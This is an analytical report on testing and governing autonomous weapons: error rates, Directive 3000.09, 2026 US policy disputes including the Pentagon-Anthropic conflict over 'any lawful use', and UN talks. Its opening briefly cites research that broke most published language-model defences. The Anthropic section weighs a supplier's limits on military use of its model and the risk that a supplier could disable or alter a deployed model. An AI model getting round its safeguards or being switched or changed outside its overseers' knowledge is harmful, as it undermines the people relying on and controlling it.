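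Adversarial testing means paying people to try to fool the system before an enemy does. It is a good way to find faults. In 2017 students at MIT printed a plastic turtle that an image classifier identified as a rifle from almost every angle. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The designers of most of those defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. An army should expect its suppliers' tests to understate weaknesses in the same way, and should hire its attackers separately. But when a good team finds no faults, the result shows only that this team found none in the time it had, and nobody can convert that into a failure rate.

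### Simulation

Simulation is the only practical way to reach very large numbers of trials. A computer can generate 30,000 encounters overnight, including rare weather and combinations of civilian traffic that no test range could stage. It can also repeat one encounter with a single change, which shows what the system reacts to.

Simulations are limited because they include only what their programmers thought of. If the programmers built both the training pictures and the simulated test from the same three-dimensional models of tanks, the machine may pass by recognising features that real tanks don't have. Even the Air Force's simulation in Las Vegas could not fully represent weather. Testers can check a simulation against a few hundred real trials, but these would probably miss an error that appears once in 10,000.

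The Pentagon's procedures have not caught up with these methods either. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) concluded that the department needed to update its policies to help modernise testing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and the uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition. The department's operational test office was under orders to shrink during this period.

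### Hard limits on place, time and target

Instead of improving the machine, an army can also make the decision easier by limiting the conditions under which the machine makes it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the principle that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to state exactly which conditions it covers. For a weapon, the claim might cover only objects within a certain range of size and speed, in one stretch of sky, between midnight and five in the morning.

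Such limits work partly by changing the share of objects that are hostile. If closing a sector to friendly aircraft raises that share from 1 to 50 per cent, the proportion of correct alarms from the system in the earlier table rises from 50 to 99 per cent, with no change to its software. The limits also reduce the variety of conditions that testers have to cover. A separate program can enforce them, and it can be small and simple enough for engineers to check line by line, which nobody can do with a trained recogniser.

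These limits vary in strength, however. Time limits are strong because clocks are hard to disrupt. A geographic boundary depends on accurate navigation, and a drone whose satellite navigation is jammed may calculate that it is still inside the boundary when it is not. A rule that permits attacks only on tanks is the weakest if the recognition software determines what counts as a tank, because software that mistakes a tractor for a tank will also treat the attack as permitted. Speed and altitude are better criteria because radar measures them directly. Closing a sector works only if others stay out of it, but a damaged aircraft may cross it on the shortest way home, and a family may drive through it because it has the only road out.

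Enough evidence looks attainable for some weapons if their use is tightly limited. A gun turret that defends a power station against drones could monitor the sky for a year with its trigger disconnected while the software records what it would have fired at. If 100 independent birds, aircraft and friendly drones pass each day, the software will have recorded its decisions on 30,000 of them within ten months, in most of the weather the turret will ever operate in. Staff would still have to label the recordings and rerun them after each software update, and they would need to test separately how accurately the turret shoots. The Navy gathered evidence about the Ship Self-Defense System in much this way.

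However, testing could not show that a drone that picks its own targets in a town meets even the loose limit of one wrong attack in 10,000 decisions. Testers would need tens of thousands of labelled encounters with civilian vehicles and people, in streets like the ones the drone will enter, and the next software update would probably arrive before they had finished. The enemy would also start disguising its lorries as soon as the first drones attacked.

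Between these extremes, an army could widen the machine's authority gradually. It might start with a few engagements that a person can still stop, investigate every one, and permit a larger number only if it finds no failures. After n engagements without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next n is about even, which suggests that 200 successful engagements would not justify permitting 2,000 more. Someone outside the unit would have to keep the count, because the crew depends on the weapon and so has an incentive to record a doubtful strike as a success.

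## Who may approve delegation: Directive 3000.09 and the disputes of 2026

An American officer can't decide alone to let a weapon choose its own targets, even if the officer believes that tests justify it. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets out which weapons need approval from senior officials and what those officials must check. In 2026 the president ordered a rewrite of the directive, a Senate committee drafted its own stricter rules, and the government fought one of its AI suppliers in court over who may set limits on a model's use.

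### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current text, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this does not mean that a human must be in the loop, although people often read it that way. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

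Suppose an officer studies a stretch of sea, confirms that no fishing boats are in it and sends in a drone to attack any warship it finds in the next two hours. The officer may well have exercised enough judgment to satisfy the directive, although nobody approves the individual attacks. Because nobody is left to catch the drone's errors, avoiding mistaken attacks depends on how well the officer knows the area and the drone's error rate.

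The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Some flexibility is sensible, since a rule strict enough for fighting in a town would leave ships unable to defend themselves. But a commander who allows 20 seconds per target could call that level of judgment appropriate, and a critic couldn't prove otherwise from the phrase alone. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the whole directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

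### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times, joined by the head of research for the first approval and the head of acquisition for the second.

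Before development, reviewers must verify that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will break off an attack or ask an operator if it can't finish within the intended time and area. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. This rule addresses distribution shift directly, but it could miss gradual change. If engineers update a drone every two weeks, none of the 26 updates in a year may count as substantial, even though together they produce a very different weapon.

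Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review. So are weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment. The directive doesn't cover cyber tools or mines. Applying its definitions to the kinds of system in the earlier cases gives roughly these results.

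| System | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on automatic, defending a ship | Autonomous, with a supervisor | Exempt |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Drone that picks its own targets in a given area | Autonomous | Required twice |
| Software that recommends targets to officers | Probably not a weapon system | Does not apply |
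| Software that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive | Does not apply |

The defensive exemption follows the argument that people have too little time to decide, which is strongest for ships under missile attack. But the exemption would probably also cover a Patriot battery like those that killed three airmen in 2003. It assumes that a supervisor can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum time for the supervisor to do so.

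Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review because an operator selects the target. An officer who clicks on a recommended target counts as having selected it, whether the officer spent five hours on it or 20 seconds. The exemption therefore relies on a person's check, but the directive doesn't require anyone to measure how often that person catches errors.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the directive cover the software that chooses targets as well as the drones that hit them. Its definition would include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands munitions from elsewhere. Maven, as American forces used it before the Minab strike, would still not be covered, because officers approved the targets. The paper also suggests covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This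 would include Maven, but it might also include programs that decide which unit gets fuel, and that would be too many programs for three senior officials to review twice each.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update. Such an update could, for example, apply the directive's testing duties to any software that nominates targets and reserve the senior signatures for weapons that attack without human approval.

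### Has anyone used the review?

Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the policy and co-wrote the West Point study of automation bias, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required the review in the first ten years. Developers may also have kept an operator in their designs to avoid it, which would be a good result only if the operator does real checking.

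Outsiders can't tell whether this has changed. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress should learn more, because the law requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the separate duty to test the weapon still applies. Under a law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must tell Congress the reason for any waiver, which weapon it covers and how long it will last. This notice is due within 30 days of the waiver, so the weapon may already have been in combat for a month when Congress receives it.

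### Testing duties without a threshold

The directive's testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and check after every later change that its safety features still work. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

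The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive doesn't specify those levels. The head of research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Testers can't know whether they need 300 clean trials or 30,000 until someone sets a threshold.

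The acceptable error rate should vary by weapon, since mistakenly firing at a bird does far less harm than mistakenly firing at a bus. The reviewers could set each weapon's limit when they approve its development, before anyone has seen the test results. If they set it after testing, they may be tempted to accept whatever rate the weapon achieved.

### A rewrite due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, so they might learn of one before the public does.

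The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations. It still orders officials to produce standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, and to plan a test range if Congress provides the money. It also asks for robust systems, defined as those that maintain their performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If that definition is taken literally, no set of trials could show that a weapon meets it, because nobody can list all the conditions the weapon wasn't designed for.

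Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, questioned the speed of the rewrite in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then withdraw permission to use their bases or airspace. That would give an enemy a reason to trick American weapons into hitting the wrong target, because a decoy that draws a drone into an allied village might do more damage to the United States than shooting the drone down.

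The administration also has a reasonable case for the revision. Officials wrote the 2023 text before targeting systems used general-purpose models, and a yearly review should catch such changes sooner than one every decade. CSIS supports the revision and warns that indefinite caution is also risky, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. However, the CSIS paper is inconsistent about how far ahead Russia is. It describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, but also says that nobody has fielded a system that is autonomous from start to finish.

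### What the Senate committee would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill five days after Trump signed the memorandum. The Republican majority accepted provisions on autonomous weapons that largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

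The draft would write the senior review into law, so a defence secretary couldn't change it by issuing a new directive. It would also specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons and stop them, with a fail-safe that permits manual control and enough data to monitor what is happening. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

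The stopping requirement is hard to apply to a drone whose link is being jammed. If the means of stopping an attack must work until impact, the rule would forbid attacks that continue after the link fails, including those on vehicles that a pilot has already marked. If the stop command only has to work while the link lasts, almost any drone would comply. Congress would have to make clear which it intends.

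Records are easier to require. A learned recogniser has no written logic to store, but it can save the image, the score, the threshold and the software version. Investigators could then rerun the decision and find out whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the setting an officer chose.

The draft also sets up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register could supply the number of errors that people stopped, which inquiries into shootings lack.

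Suppose that in one year reviewers stop 40 wrong recommendations and miss 10, a catch rate of 80 per cent. If they report only half of the 40, the register will show 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent. If they report all 40 but investigators discover only two of the 10 wrong strikes that resulted, it will show 40 out of 42, or 95 per cent. The second error is more dangerous because it makes a weak check look almost perfect, and armies often can't inspect the places they bomb. American aviation offers pilots confidentiality and some protection from penalties to encourage them to report their own mistakes, and a military register would probably need similar terms.

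A separate section of the draft would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects its personnel's fighting skills. Those skills also matter for the human check, as Hawley's account of Patriot crews suggests.

On 5 June the House Armed Services Committee approved a more limited version, which would direct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its own policy but leave the details to the department. In the summer Liang judged that the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress. They will be binding only if they are included in a final bill that becomes law.

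### Nuclear launch

The Senate draft's only outright ban would prohibit the Pentagon from using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement was not legally binding.

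There is a strong argument for exempting nuclear launch decisions from the usual weighing of error rates. One wrong launch could kill millions, and nobody can run realistic trials of a nuclear attack. Delay is also less dangerous than it is for a destroyer captain, because submarines at sea can survive a first strike and retaliate later.

The ban covers the decision but not the information used to make it, so software could still detect an attack, estimate its size and rank the replies on a president's screen. A president with ten minutes to decide would have to judge whether the warning was real, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, but might not have his knowledge of the warning system. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill that would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that part. A wider ban would also have a drawback, since software may be better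 than tired officers at telling sunlight on clouds from a missile.

### More drones and fewer testers

All of these rules depend on people who can carry out the tests. The directive gives several of the main duties to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's office for testing weapons under realistic conditions. The office helps to set the standards, approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and judges whether their weapons have met the standards. The Senate draft would give it more work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

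In June 2026, GAO found that the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes. Many of these programmes have nothing to do with autonomous weapons. The other 95 or so must still be tested, mostly by the armed services that want to buy the weapons. If oversight shrank in line with the proposed budget, the office would oversee only five programmes.

Funding for autonomous weapons, by contrast, is rising. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 to speed up its drone programmes, began with $225 million. CSIS puts the request for 2027 at about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Buying thousands of drones costs more than testing a few, so the testing budget needn't grow as fast, but it is harder to see why it should fall.

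On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to Peniston (2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), it would be the twelfth combatant command. Combatant commands are headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a type of warfare. An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial capability. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if none comes.

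Testing policy will take longer to change. GAO made 13 recommendations for improving it in December 2025, including bringing testers into programmes early. The department fully accepted seven of them, but GAO still listed all 13 as open in March 2026.

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update of Directive 3000.09 |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing AI in national security |
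| End of 2026 | Revised testing policies for the department and the Air Force |
| 1 October 2027 | Autonomous Warfare Command reaches initial capability |
| End of 2027 | Revised testing policies for the Army and most of those for the Navy |
| January 2028 | Revised rules for buying weapons |

On this timetable the command would begin work before the Army and Navy had finished revising their testing policies. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the equipment-buying powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Special Operations Command already both buys and uses weapons, which can shorten the time between a soldier's complaint and a repair. But this arrangement would also give the people who want a drone soonest more say over how thoroughly it is tested, which makes an independent test office more necessary.

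*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a GAO report from October in which officials said that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons with target recognition. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's principles, so failing to follow the guidelines can also mean failing to comply with the directive.

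### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of Maven, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar its own contractors from working with the company. Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began the next day.

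Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

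Kelly and colleagues found inconsistent answers and visual mistakes in general-purpose models, which gives this objection some support. A developer also knows things about its model that a buyer may not, such as which tasks the model fails in training.

But reliability depends on the whole weapon and how it is used. A model that plans a drone's route over open sea, with a simple program keeping the drone inside a closed area, poses a different risk from the same model choosing targets in a street. A ban on the whole category ignores this difference. A supplier that objects on grounds of reliability should also be able to say what test results would remove its objection. A contract could have permitted each use once the weapon met a stated error limit in independent trials.

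The government's main argument is that an elected government should decide how military software is used because, unlike a company's executives, it answers to voters and courts for how it fights. If each supplier sets its own limits, a commander might discover during a war that the software on one ship won't carry out an order that the software on another would. The law and the directive already restrict autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon can argue that a private veto adds a second set of rules written by people without its responsibilities.

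Permitting "any lawful use" does not solve the reliability problem. A weapon can be legal to own and still perform badly at the task an officer gives it, and the department finds this out through the tests and reviews described above. The government wants to leave the judgment to its own institutions, but its proposal to cut the office that does much of this work weakens its case.

Its other argument, that a supplier able to alter its model is a security risk, deserves to be taken seriously whatever one thinks of the dispute. The company could disable or change the model in a crisis, and an enemy who broke into the company might do the same. Even a well-meant update would make earlier test results unreliable. NSPM-11 therefore orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

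That risk isn't specific to Anthropic. Any developer of a learned model shapes its behaviour in training, and no inspector can find everything the model will do by reading through it. Running the model on government computers and controlling its updates would stop a supplier from switching it off, but wouldn't reveal behaviour already trained into it. The memorandum also criticises dependence on single suppliers. Buying from several helps if one withdraws, though their models may share the same weaknesses. CSIS would have the military own the software that coordinates its drones, so that no chief executive's decision could interrupt it.

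Each side has so far won one court ruling. In August a federal court in California found one designation of Anthropic to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. These cases concern speech and the government's powers over its suppliers, so neither side has had to prove how often Claude would choose a wrong target.

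The dispute also affects other suppliers. According to the summary of a Council on Foreign Relations commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz, NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. The memorandum's own wording is broader and vaguer. It refers to companies with a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, and it lets agencies grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that finds a serious fault in its model might hesitate to warn against a use if doing so could look like such a pattern. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by stating that reports of technical limits will never count against a company.

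### The talks at the United Nations

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts had to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. Because the talks work by consensus, one government can block a result that nearly all the others want.

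Russia has long argued that existing law is enough and opposes a new binding treaty. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while 166 countries voted in favour. China has said it supports banning some autonomous weapons, but it defines that group narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the talks lists five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it learns and expands its abilities by itself. A drone that accepts a recall order during part of its flight could fall outside that definition even if it chooses whom to kill.

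Sayler points out in *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that lethal autonomous weapons could operate where communications fail, and that more countries may consider them as AI improves. A country that expects jamming has a strong reason to refuse a ban unless its enemies accept one too, and it would have trouble checking whether they had complied. Inspectors can count missile silos from orbit, but a software update can let a drone attack without the pilot's approval it previously needed.
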